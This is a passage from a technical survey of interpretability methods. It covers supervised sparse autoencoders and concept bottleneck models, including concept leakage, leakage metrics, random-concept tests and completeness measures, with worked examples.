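All these results come from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and short questions built from templates. Yang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write more varied questions, but left them out of the main tests because GPT-2 often couldn't answer them. In a larger test with 91 relations from the knowledge base Freebase, diagonal accuracy was 95.6%. On unfamiliar wordings or people, the correct latent had the highest value 75.7% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. The larger test didn't measure whether the latents could control answers.

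### G-SAE: labels from the start

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler procedure on a larger language model, Llama 3 8B. Its G-SAE normally trains with concept labels from the start and has only two losses, one for reconstruction and one for the labels. A sigmoid keeps every latent between 0 and 1, so a reserved latent can be compared directly with a label of 0 (absent) or 1 (present). Unlike AlignSAE, G-SAE has no loss to keep the concept out of the free latents.

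The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. When a dataset has labels only for whole passages, every token in a toxic passage counts as toxic.

Härle and colleagues score how well a single latent isolates a concept:

score = a₀ · (local + global) / 2

Here a₀ is the accuracy of the best single latent at detecting the concept. The local part is 2(a₀ − a₁), where a₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after removing the first. The global part is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more latents. A perfect latent scores 1, because it detects the concept without error and every other latent performs at chance.

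For one publicly available SAE, the best latent had an accuracy of 0.75, a local part of 0.10 and a global part of 0.79, which gives a score of about 0.33. Across all the concepts, G-SAE had an average score of 0.52, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary SAE trained on the same data. The average accuracy of the best latents was 0.86 for G-SAE and 0.70 for the ordinary SAE.

The reserved latents didn't fully isolate their concepts. For toxicity, the best latent was 78% accurate, but the local part was only 0.14, so the next best latent was still about 71% accurate, slightly better than the ordinary SAE's best latent at 69%. This second latent responded mainly to swear words, so it seems to represent part of the broader concept.

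Härle and colleagues then steered Llama with the dictionary vectors of the reserved latents. They scored the resulting text by averaging a measure of the intended effect and a rating of language quality.

| Method | Less toxicity | Shakespearean style | Less private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Vector from labelled examples (DiffVec) | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
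| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

G-SAE did best on all three tasks, though its lead on toxicity was only 0.01. It tied with DiffVec when the goal was to reduce toxicity and add Shakespearean style at the same time.

Researchers can also add the label loss to an existing SAE, which takes a few million tokens instead of the billions needed to train one from scratch. This raised the isolation score from 0.42 to 0.49 for toxicity, from 0.37 to 0.46 for Shakespearean style and from 0.24 to 0.33 for private information.

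The recovered cross-entropy, which measures how well Llama still predicts text from the reconstructions, fell from 0.991 to about 0.98 for the first two datasets and to 0.897 for private information. Härle and colleagues note that labelling quickly becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows.

### Concept-SAE: where a concept is in the image

The methods above give each concept a single value. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also represents where the concept is in the image. For every image and concept, a vision-language model labels the concept present or absent, and a segmentation model marks its position. If the label is "absent", the researchers erase the mark.

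An encoder learns to predict the presence score and the position from a vision model's activations, and a decoder then learns to reconstruct the activations from these predictions. Ding and colleagues train the free latents afterwards, on the part of the activations that the concepts do not reconstruct. CB-SAE and AlignSAE instead learn their free latents first and add concepts later.

To test whether the positions help, they trained the concept part on facial features only and divided its reconstruction error in the background by its error in the face. The ratio was between 1.40 and 1.47 in three layers of a ResNet-18 classifier, so the concept part reconstructed faces better than backgrounds. A comparison method that learned only from presence labels had ratios of about 1.

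Ding and colleagues also edited the scores for photographs of people whose gender the classifier had got wrong. Raising "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men, or lowering them to 0 for women, corrected many of the predictions. Changing the scores can therefore change the prediction, but the researchers chose the edits knowing the right answers, so their success doesn't establish that a low "beard" score caused the original mistake.

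The method inherits any errors in the two labelling models. It also works better for objects and body parts than for concepts without a clear location, such as a texture or the mood of a scene.

### Does supervision find the mapping or create it?

A one-to-one match between reserved latents and concepts may come from the labels rather than the network. If a linear encoder can distinguish all six relations in the biographies, it could probably also learn a latent for an arbitrary group of them, such as "birth date or employer". A good match for that latent wouldn't mean GPT-2 represents the group as one concept.

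Yang and colleagues concede this about AlignSAE, calling the one-to-one mapping "a product of the supervised training objective". They claim only that GPT-2 encodes the relevant information in a form that a linear method can read. They also compare AlignSAE with an unsupervised SAE, which spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents, but this doesn't settle the matter. By definition, their count for AlignSAE includes only the reserved latents, so it could not exceed six whatever the free latents contained.

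Labels alone aren't enough to create the mapping, however. The same training left diagonal accuracy close to chance at layer 0, so success at layer 6 depends on what GPT-2 represents there. A linear probe provides the same kind of evidence, but the swaps also show that the reserved directions can change GPT-2's answers.

On a harder task, reserved latents matched their concepts perfectly but had little control over the answer. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on questions that combine two of 20 relations, such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" The correct reserved latent had the highest value every time, at both steps, but swaps succeeded at most 7.86% of the time, compared with 1.5% to 2.7% for an unsupervised SAE. The researchers suggest that a change at one position can't redirect a computation that also draws on many earlier tokens.

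The objection also applies to CB-SAE, whose labels come from CLIP. In the version for LLaVA-MORE, the activations come from DINOv2, so a concept unit learns to predict CLIP's labels from DINOv2's representation, which may not be organized around the same concept.

Another option is to reserve a direction for a concept while training the network itself. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes a small network that compresses and reconstructs colors. Training used about 83 labelled examples, 0.09% of the total, to pull the network's representation of red toward a chosen direction. Removing that direction from the activations disrupted the reconstruction of red but not of unrelated colors. Permanently deleting the corresponding weights also damaged cyan, until the researchers added losses that kept other colors out of the reserved dimension. The supervision creates the mapping, but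 the network learns to compute with it. The researchers have yet to test the method on transformers.

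## Faithfulness and information leakage

Suppose a model classifies a photograph as a robin, and the explanation lists a single unit, "red breast". The explanation implies three claims:

- The name fits the unit, so the unit responds to red breasts.
- The unit affects the network, so changing its value can change the answer.
- The explanation accounts for the prediction, so the listed unit is enough to produce the answer.

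Researchers use the word "faithful" for all three, but each can be true while another is false.

| Case | Name fits | Unit affects the answer | Explanation accounts for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to red breasts, but the final classifier gives it a weight of zero | Yes | No | No |
| The unit responds to lawns in the background, and the classifier uses nothing else | No | Yes | Yes |
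| The unit responds to red breasts and adds 2 points to the robin score, but 200 unlisted units add 8 | Yes | Yes | No |

Each claim about a concept-based explanation needs its own evidence. Tests with edited images, such as TAPAScore, check whether a name fits, while steerability scores mainly measure whether a unit affects the output. To find out whether an explanation accounts for a prediction, researchers have to remove everything the explanation leaves out and see whether the prediction stays the same.

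CBMs make the last two claims easier to check, because anyone can read the weights of a linear final layer. However, De Santis and colleagues point out that the concept predictor is still a black box. Nobody has a systematic way to check whether it learned a concept as intended or relies on something that usually occurs with it. Another problem is leakage, where the concept values can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

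### How a concept value can carry extra information

Suppose two bird species both have red breasts, but a unit named "red breast" outputs 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. If values above 0.5 count as "present", the unit is right every time. The final classifier can still use the difference to tell the species apart:

score(species A) = 10 · red breast

score(species B) = 8

Species A gets 9 points if the value is 0.9, so the model predicts A, but only 7 points if the value is 0.7, so the model predicts B. The explanation lists "red breast" in both cases, although that property can't distinguish the two species. A person who sees the red breast on a bird of species B and corrects the value from 0.7 to 1 will turn a right answer into a wrong one.

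In joint training, the loss for the answer pushes the concept predictor to create the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. In sequential training, that loss does not affect the concept predictor, but it may still produce a gap because species B has a paler breast, and the final classifier can learn to use the gap.

Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 would remove the gap. Researchers call a CBM "hard" if it does this and "soft" if it passes on probabilities.

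### An early warning

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested how much information a concept layer passes on by shrinking it to one unit. They trained a separate model for each of the ten concepts, using the knee X-rays from the original CBM experiments, and compared these models with an "oracle" that predicts the arthritis grade from the concept's true value. If a unit encodes only its concept, its model shouldn't do much better than the oracle.

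| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle (true concept values) | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model had a much lower error than the oracle for every concept. A joint model with one concept also did almost as well as one with all ten, so a single unit must have carried much more information about the grade than its concept does. The sequential and independent models had errors closer to the oracle's.

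Margeloiu and colleagues also examined bird models with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a unit. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too, so joint training can't be the only cause. All photographs of a species have the same concept labels in this dataset, so a network could predict leg color by recognizing the species from any part of its body. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs, so the maps are weaker evidence than the X-ray errors.

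### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training requires each unit to predict its concept, so the unit must contain the information needed to do so.
2. Training does not penalize the unit for containing anything else. In the extreme case, a unit could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.
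3. A list of concepts rarely determines the answer completely, so other information from the image would improve the answer.
4. The loss for the answer therefore rewards units that carry this other information.

They conclude that the concept layer can pass information other than the listed concepts to the final classifier. In statistical terms, each unit is sufficient for its concept (it contains all the information about the concept) but not minimal (it can also contain other information).

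Leakage also creates a problem for interventions. To tell a model that a concept is present, someone has to set the concept's unit to a value, but if the unit also encodes other things, no single value means "present". Many CBMs turn a unit's raw value into a probability with a sigmoid, so a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite raw value. The usual workaround is to set the unit to the 95th percentile of its values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues object that this ignores how the raw values are distributed and may overwrite unrelated information.

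The argument is strongest for joint training. It shows that joint training allows and rewards leakage, but not how much occurs in practice. The argument is weaker for independent training, because neither part is trained using the other.

The proposed remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a loss that pulls each unit toward a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Apart from constant factors, training minimizes

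L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C,ⱼ + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where L_Y is the error in the answer, L_C,ⱼ is the error in concept j, zⱼ is the unit's raw value, and β and γ set the weight of each part. Training also adds random noise to the units, which hides small differences that remain.

In the example with two red-breasted species, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to raw values of about 2.2 and 0.85. The new loss pulls both toward 3, which shrinks the difference the classifier can use. An intervention then sets the unit to 3 or −3, the same values used as targets in training.

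To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties off the concept list and measured how much the concept layer still revealed about them. The leakage figures below are the share of uncertainty about these hidden properties that the concept layer removes, beyond what the true concept values already reveal. In the robot images, the task is to identify the shape of an object on a robot arm, and the hidden property is the arm's horizontal position.

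| Model | Robot images: leakage | Robot images: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The ordinary CBM identified nearly every object in the robot images, although the listed concepts include little about shape. Two variants that limit the final classifier to the concept predictions reached only 24.2% accuracy, so most of the CBM's accuracy came from leaked information. The CBM also retained some information about the arm's vertical position, which is irrelevant to identifying the object.

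Stopping the leak therefore lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this shouldn't count against their method, since the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. Someone who needs an accurate classifier would still need better concepts.

The remedy was less effective on real photographs. Even the strictest version removed only about a third of the leakage on bird photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still difficult for varied images.

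### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores based on mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares a concept's predicted value ĉ with its true value c:

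CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

CTL is above zero when a concept's predicted value reveals more about the answer y than its true value does. For example, suppose the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present, and each concept is independently present in half of all inputs. The true value of one concept removes about 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. If its predicted value reveals the answer completely, CTL is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

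Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs on a task of this type. When they gave the concept labels very little weight in training, the predicted values of the first concept followed the answer more closely than they followed the concept.

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison between two concepts, measuring how much more the concepts' predicted values reveal about each other than their true values do. A model might benefit from this leakage because one concept's value can then compensate for an error in another.

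Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage entirely. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, two CBMs predicted both the concepts and the answers almost perfectly. Replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values left one model's accuracy unchanged but lowered the other's by about 67 percentage points. The model that lost accuracy also had higher values for both leakage scores.

Across eight datasets or dataset versions, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost through such interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older score. CTL and ICL were also close to zero for hard CBMs, as they should be, while the older score was not.

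Parisini and colleagues then varied the design of the models to find the causes of leakage:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage increased when the concept labels had little weight in training. Raising the weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it.
- **Overly expressive concept values.** Models that passed on unbounded scores leaked more than models that passed on probabilities.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing a significant share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 cases.
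- **A final classifier that is too simple.** Leakage increased in 7 of 9 cases when the answer depended on the concepts in a way that a linear classifier couldn't represent.

They recommend training several classifiers on the true concept values before building a CBM. If even the most flexible one predicts the answer poorly, the concept list is probably incomplete, and a soft CBM is likely to fill the gap with leaked information.

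### Why interventions and leakage scores can mislead

A CBM leaks if correcting its concepts makes its answers worse, but it may also leak when corrections help, as in concept embedding models (CEMs). A CEM represents each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The final classifier receives a mixture of the two, weighted by the concept's predicted probability. The vectors vary from image to image, so they can carry much other information.

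CEM training sometimes replaces the predicted probability with the true value, so the classifier receives only the vector that matches that value. The model can therefore learn to put more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other one. Interventions then help partly because they select the more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues found this pattern on two of five datasets.

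A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for an energy-based CBM. The energy-based model scores lowest because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept values therefore don't have to carry extra information, but they also don't explain the answer. Each figure comes from a single training run.

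*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses two tests that don't require estimating mutual information. One randomly reassigns the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then contain no information about the image or its category, so if the model still classifies well, it must get its information some other way. The other test measures the model's accuracy when it classifies from its own concept predictions and when it classifies from the true concept values. Lower accuracy with the true values suggests that the model relied on information in its predictions other than the concepts.

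Label-free CBMs, whose concept labels come from CLIP, leaked strongly in these tests because their final classifier can recover the category from the exact concept values. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

### When random words work as well as concepts

If a CBM's accuracy depended on what its concepts mean, replacing them with random words should greatly reduce it. Srivastava and colleagues proved that this isn't necessarily so. They considered an activation of d numbers and a concept layer made of k random directions with no training at all. Any linear classifier that uses the activation directly has a weight vector w. A linear classifier that uses the random concept layer can approximate its scores with an average squared error of at most

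v (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

where v is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. Once the layer has as many units as the activation has numbers, the approximation is exact.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a random concept layer has the units "pizza" = h₁ + h₂ and "cloud" = h₁ − h₂. Half their sum is h₁ and half their difference is h₂, so the final classifier can recover the whole activation, whatever the units are called.

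Srivastava and colleagues also tested random layers, limiting the final classifier to an average of five concepts per category. On the bird photographs, a random layer with 512 units reached 68.9% accuracy, about 15 percentage points more than the label-free CBM and only 7 less than VLG-CBM. Accuracy was lower on ImageNet (41.5%) and on the bird photographs when the activations came from CLIP (25.4%).

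In their random-word test, De Santis and colleagues trained the concept layer on labels for meaningless concepts. They replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM with a phrase such as "bird pizza" and left the rest of the method unchanged. On the bird photographs, the model came close to the original network's 76.7% accuracy with only about 1.5 concepts per decision, just as it did with real names.

VLG-CBM labels each photograph using only the concept list for its own species. If "bird pizza" is only on the robin list, only robins can receive that label, so a unit that learns it learns to recognize robins. CTL would miss this problem if it treated these labels as the true concept values, because the labels already reveal the species.

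De Santis and colleagues then had the detector search for every phrase in every photograph. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts, and real concepts did slightly better when each decision used only a few. They repeated the test with M-CBM, whose concepts come from an SAE. Real concepts did clearly better when each decision used three to five, but random words did about as well when it used ten or more. The meaning of the concepts therefore seems to matter for M-CBM's accuracy only when the final classifier uses few of them.

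### Counting the concepts behind a decision

These results are a reason to compare CBMs at the same number of concepts. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), which counts the nonzero weights in the final layer and divides by the number of categories:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights) / (number of categories)

A low NEC also makes explanations more complete. Many CBMs use hundreds of concepts but show only the five most important ones. To test whether those five are enough, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions, and 81% and 98% for two other methods. It changed only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM's short explanations therefore account for almost all of its predictions, even though the random-word test shows that this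 accuracy doesn't depend on what the concept names mean.

NEC has a disadvantage when there are few categories. With three categories, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, which may be too few if the images in a category vary a lot. For example, ImageNet's pineapple category includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field, which need different concepts.

De Santis and colleagues therefore proposed the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts concepts separately for each image. A concept's contribution to a category is the absolute value of its score times its weight. NCC is the smallest number of concepts needed to reach a chosen share of the total contribution, averaged over images and categories.

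Suppose five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4 to a category's score, for a total of 10. Reaching 95% of the total requires 9.5. The three largest contributions add up to 9, and the fourth brings the sum to 9.6, so NCC is 4. At 100%, NCC would be 5, the number of nonzero weights. In general, NCC at 100% equals NEC, provided no concept score is exactly zero.

In the M-CBM for skin lesions, an NCC of 5 at 95% left 47 concepts with nonzero weights, while an NEC of 5 left 29. The extra concepts can appear in explanations for the images that need them. However, explanations under NCC can leave out a small part of the concepts' contributions, which could decide the answer when two categories have nearly equal scores.

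Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage because the final classifier can no longer combine hundreds of units to reconstruct the activation. But it doesn't limit how much information each unit carries. The "red breast" unit distinguished two species by itself, and VLG-CBM needed only one or two meaningless concepts per decision. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, since CBMs trained on random words are still much more accurate than chance.

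### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, although most researchers treat it as a defect. For example, a model can't reliably identify reptiles if its concept list omits "scales" and it has no other way to pass on that information. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that leaks nothing will often be too inaccurate to use.

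Espinosa Zarlenga responds to three common objections:

- **Leakage makes interventions unreliable.** It needn't, if training also minimizes the error in the answer when all the concepts have their true values.
- **Leakage makes models uninterpretable.** Such claims are hard to test without an agreed definition of interpretability. If the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.
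- **Leakage makes models unsafe.** Relying on misleading cues is a real danger, but it affects neural networks in general.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments using concepts doctors can read from a local biopsy, such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of these concepts, so the model may encode information about spread in its value for tumor grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

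The training method that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends addresses the danger in that correction, because the model also learns to give good answers from true concept values. But the explanation is still incomplete when nobody intervenes, because the doctor sees "tumor grade" as the reason for a recommendation that depends partly on whether the cancer has spread. Whether leakage is acceptable therefore depends on whether people use the concepts mainly to correct the model or to understand its answers.

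### Removing concepts to test an explanation

Rao and colleagues tested whether the named latents in DN-CBM affect its predictions in the expected way. They used Waterbirds-100, a dataset whose training images show every landbird on land and every waterbird on water, so a model can learn to classify the background instead of the bird. The test images include all four combinations of bird and background.

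The researchers trained a DN-CBM with five concepts for each class. They then either kept only the bird-related concepts or removed only those. The table gives the accuracy on the test images.

| Test images | All concepts | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
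| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

Without the bird concepts, the model mostly classified the background. It was right when bird and background matched, and usually wrong when they didn't. With only the bird concepts, it did much better on the mismatched images and slightly worse on the matched ones. The latents' names were therefore accurate enough to separate birds from backgrounds, and the latents affected the predictions as their names suggest.

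The test is weaker evidence about whether each latent is named correctly, because it removes concepts in groups. A latent named after one kind of bird could respond to a different kind and still belong in the right group. The model with only bird concepts misclassified 29% of waterbirds on land, so some of its bird latents may partly respond to the background.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) measures how well a few latents account for a prediction. Its SAE represents several vision models at once, which in the main experiment were ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. A learned gate divides the latents between a dictionary shared by all the models and a private dictionary for each model.

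For each vision model, Zhu and Luo trained a linear classifier on its activations, then gave the classifier the SAE's reconstructions instead. They ranked the latents by how much each contributed to the score of the image's correct category. Let s be this score with all latents, s_keep the score with only the top k latents, and s_remove the score without them. The two measures are averages over images:

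sufficiency = (s − s_keep) / |s|

comprehensiveness = (s − s_remove) / |s|

Suppose the full score is 10. If the top ten latents alone give a score of 8, sufficiency is 0.2. If removing them lowers the score to 3, comprehensiveness is 0.7. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, because the selected latents then reproduce most of the score. Either can fall outside 0 to 1. For example, if the discarded latents had lowered the score for the correct category, keeping only the top ten might raise it to 12, giving a sufficiency of −0.2.

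Using only the top ten shared latents, the classifier made the same prediction as it did from the full reconstruction for 62% to 88% of images, depending on the vision model. Removing those ten left the prediction unchanged for only 26% to 48% of images. The shared latents also did better on both measures than a dictionary of random perpendicular directions, so a few of them account for much of this classifier's behavior.

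However, the comparison uses the SAE's reconstruction, which on average explained only about 60% of the variance in the activations. It also uses a classifier that Zhu and Luo trained, so the result may not apply to the original vision models' outputs. Neither measure uses the latents' names, so ten latents could have excellent scores even if every name were wrong.

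## Completeness and the accuracy of concept-based classifiers

Even if every unit has an accurate name, the named concepts may leave out much of what a network uses. Researchers measure what is missing in three ways. Coverage is the share of a concept vocabulary for which they find at least one latent. Reconstruction quality is how closely an SAE can rebuild the network's activations. Completeness is how well the network's predictions can be recovered from the concepts alone.

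Suppose an activation consists of three independent numbers with equal variance. They measure how hooked a bird's beak is, how dark its wings are and how bright the background is. The vocabulary has a term for each, but the network uses only the beak to decide whether the bird is an eagle. The table compares three possible SAEs.

| What the latents represent | Coverage | Variance explained | Completeness |
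|---|---|---|---|
| Wings and background | 67% | 67% | None |
| Beak | 33% | 33% | Full |
| Mixtures that together determine all three numbers | 0% | 100% | Full |

A classifier can recover everything from the mixtures even though they match no term on the list, so an SAE can do well on recovery and badly on matching.

### How many listed concepts an SAE covers

Before pruning their Matryoshka SAE of 65,536 latents, Kulkarni and colleagues measured its coverage of five lists of concepts. For each list, CLIP-Dissect gave every latent the best-fitting name, and a concept counted as covered if at least one latent received its name.

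| List | Concepts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden (visual attributes and objects) | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| ImageNet-related concepts from VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| ImageNet-related concepts from DECIDER | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the SAE captures simple visual concepts well but covers broader lists poorly. However, the same SAE covered more concepts with each longer list. Each latent gets only one name, so near-synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" cannot both name the same latent, and longer lists tend to contain more near-synonyms. The list of 20,000 English words also includes many that no image could show.

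High coverage can also be misleading, because CLIP-Dissect names every latent, even if no word fits. If 65,536 latents received names at random, they would cover about 96% of the 20,000 words and almost all of the shorter lists. A better measure would count only the distinct names that pass a separate test.

### What a missing match means

If no latent has the name "striped belly", there are several possible reasons:

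- The vision model doesn't represent striped bellies.
- The model represents them, but the SAE loses this information.
- A latent responds to striped bellies, but another name fits it better.
- Several latents share the concept, and none of them matches it well alone.
- CLIP scores the phrase poorly, or the images used for naming show too few striped bellies.

Linear probes can help with the first two. If a probe detects striped bellies from the original activations but not from the SAE's reconstructions, the SAE has probably lost the information.

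Researchers can check whether a concept is represented by a latent with another name, or by a group of latents, by starting from the concept and searching for latents that match it. FBMP, a matching method from Klotz and colleagues, does this with labelled images. It can assign the same latent to several attributes, so it may find a match for a concept that seems missing when researchers count names.

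FBMP can also miss information because it records only whether a latent is active. Suppose a latent is weakly active for solid bellies and strongly active for striped ones. The strength of its activation distinguishes the two, but FBMP treats it as active for both. Klotz and colleagues chose this rule because they consider such a latent not specific enough.

The coverage figures therefore show only which names CLIP-Dissect assigned. The SAE may still represent the other 27% to 45% of the ImageNet-related concepts, which Kulkarni and colleagues suggest it lacks.

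### Measuring completeness

Coverage counts all listed concepts equally, including those that have no effect on the network's answers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, instead measure how accurately the network can classify inputs using only a given set of concepts:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance)

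Here A_network is the original network's accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores. In practice, they estimate A_concepts in three steps:

1. They take the dot product of each concept's direction with the activation for each part of the input, such as an image patch. They set low values to zero and rescale the rest.
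2. A small network with 500 hidden units learns to convert these scores back into an activation.
3. The original network's remaining layers, which stay unchanged, predict the answer from that activation.

If the network is right 90% of the time, predictions from the concepts alone are right 80% of the time, and chance is 50%, completeness is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. Yeh and colleagues keep the network's original final layers so that the score reflects the network under study, since a new classifier might solve the task in a different way.

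Completeness is measured for a set of concepts, and a concept that seems useless alone can be essential to the set. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is independently present in half of all inputs. Either concept alone predicts the answer no better than guessing, so its completeness is 0, but the two together have a completeness of 1.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Their version, ConceptSHAP, averages how much adding a concept raises completeness over all possible orders of adding the concepts. In the example, whichever concept comes second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5.

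They also trained concept directions to maximize completeness, with an extra term that encouraged each direction to match similar parts of different inputs. On a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts trained this way had a completeness of 0.97. Since chance accuracy is 50%, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%.

One of the four concepts matched phrases containing words such as "worst" and "awful", and another matched "excellent" and "perfectly". Adding five phrases typical of the "worst" concept to the end of each test review lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, where 1 is positive. Phrases typical of the "excellent" concept raised it to 0.678. The network therefore responds to these concepts. However, the ConceptSHAP values add up to about 0.90, when by definition they should add up to the completeness score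 of 0.97.

A complete set of concepts isn't necessarily understandable. Yeh and colleagues point out that if completeness is high but people can't make sense of the concepts, the network may rely on something hard to explain.

### When good reconstruction guarantees completeness

An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly must be complete, because the rest of the network receives exactly the same numbers as before. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, extend this to imperfect reconstruction:

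completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error

The fidelity error is the typical difference between the network's output from the original activation and its output from the reconstruction. The completeness error is the smallest difference that any function of the concept values could achieve. L is the largest factor by which the network's remaining layers can magnify a change in the activation. For example, if L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the fidelity error can't exceed 0.6.

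This measure compares the concepts' predictions with the network's own outputs, while Yeh and colleagues compare them with the correct labels. If a network and a concept-based classifier are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of inputs. The concept-based classifier would still have a completeness score of 1 under Yeh and colleagues' definition, even though it doesn't reproduce the network's behavior.

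Kůr and colleagues tested the guarantee on a ResNet-50 with 5 to 50 concepts and five kinds of autoencoder, including an SAE. The actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the guaranteed maximum when measured just before the final layer, and about a tenth at an earlier point. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. At the earlier point, errors in different parts of the image also partly canceled each other out.

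They then trained new functions to predict the outputs from the concept values. These functions reduced the error by at most about 9%, so reconstructing the activation was almost as good as the best method they found for using the concepts.

The way an SAE combines its latents also determines whether their individual contributions explain the whole score. If the decoder and the network's final layer are both linear, the contributions and a constant add up exactly to the score computed from the reconstruction. With a nonlinear decoder, they may not, and the guaranteed upper bound on the error was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error, so the bound is of little practical use.

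The guarantee works in only one direction, since the "beak" SAE in the first table was complete although it explained just a third of the variance. Kůr and colleagues also stress that their results do not show what the concepts mean.

### When a relevant concept is missing

A missing concept can lower accuracy and also make the listed concepts seem to contradict one another. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a person who believes the Earth is flat. This person knows two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, and expects one to rise as the other falls. But a diver who descends toward the Earth's center can get closer to both poles at once. The contradiction disappears only when the person adds depth as a third concept.

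To detect such cases, they train a CBM on the known concepts and an SAE on the same activations. They then measure the similarity between the directions of two known concepts, and between each of those and an SAE latent. The three are frustrated if

sign(similarity of the known concepts) ≠ sign(s₁ · s₂)

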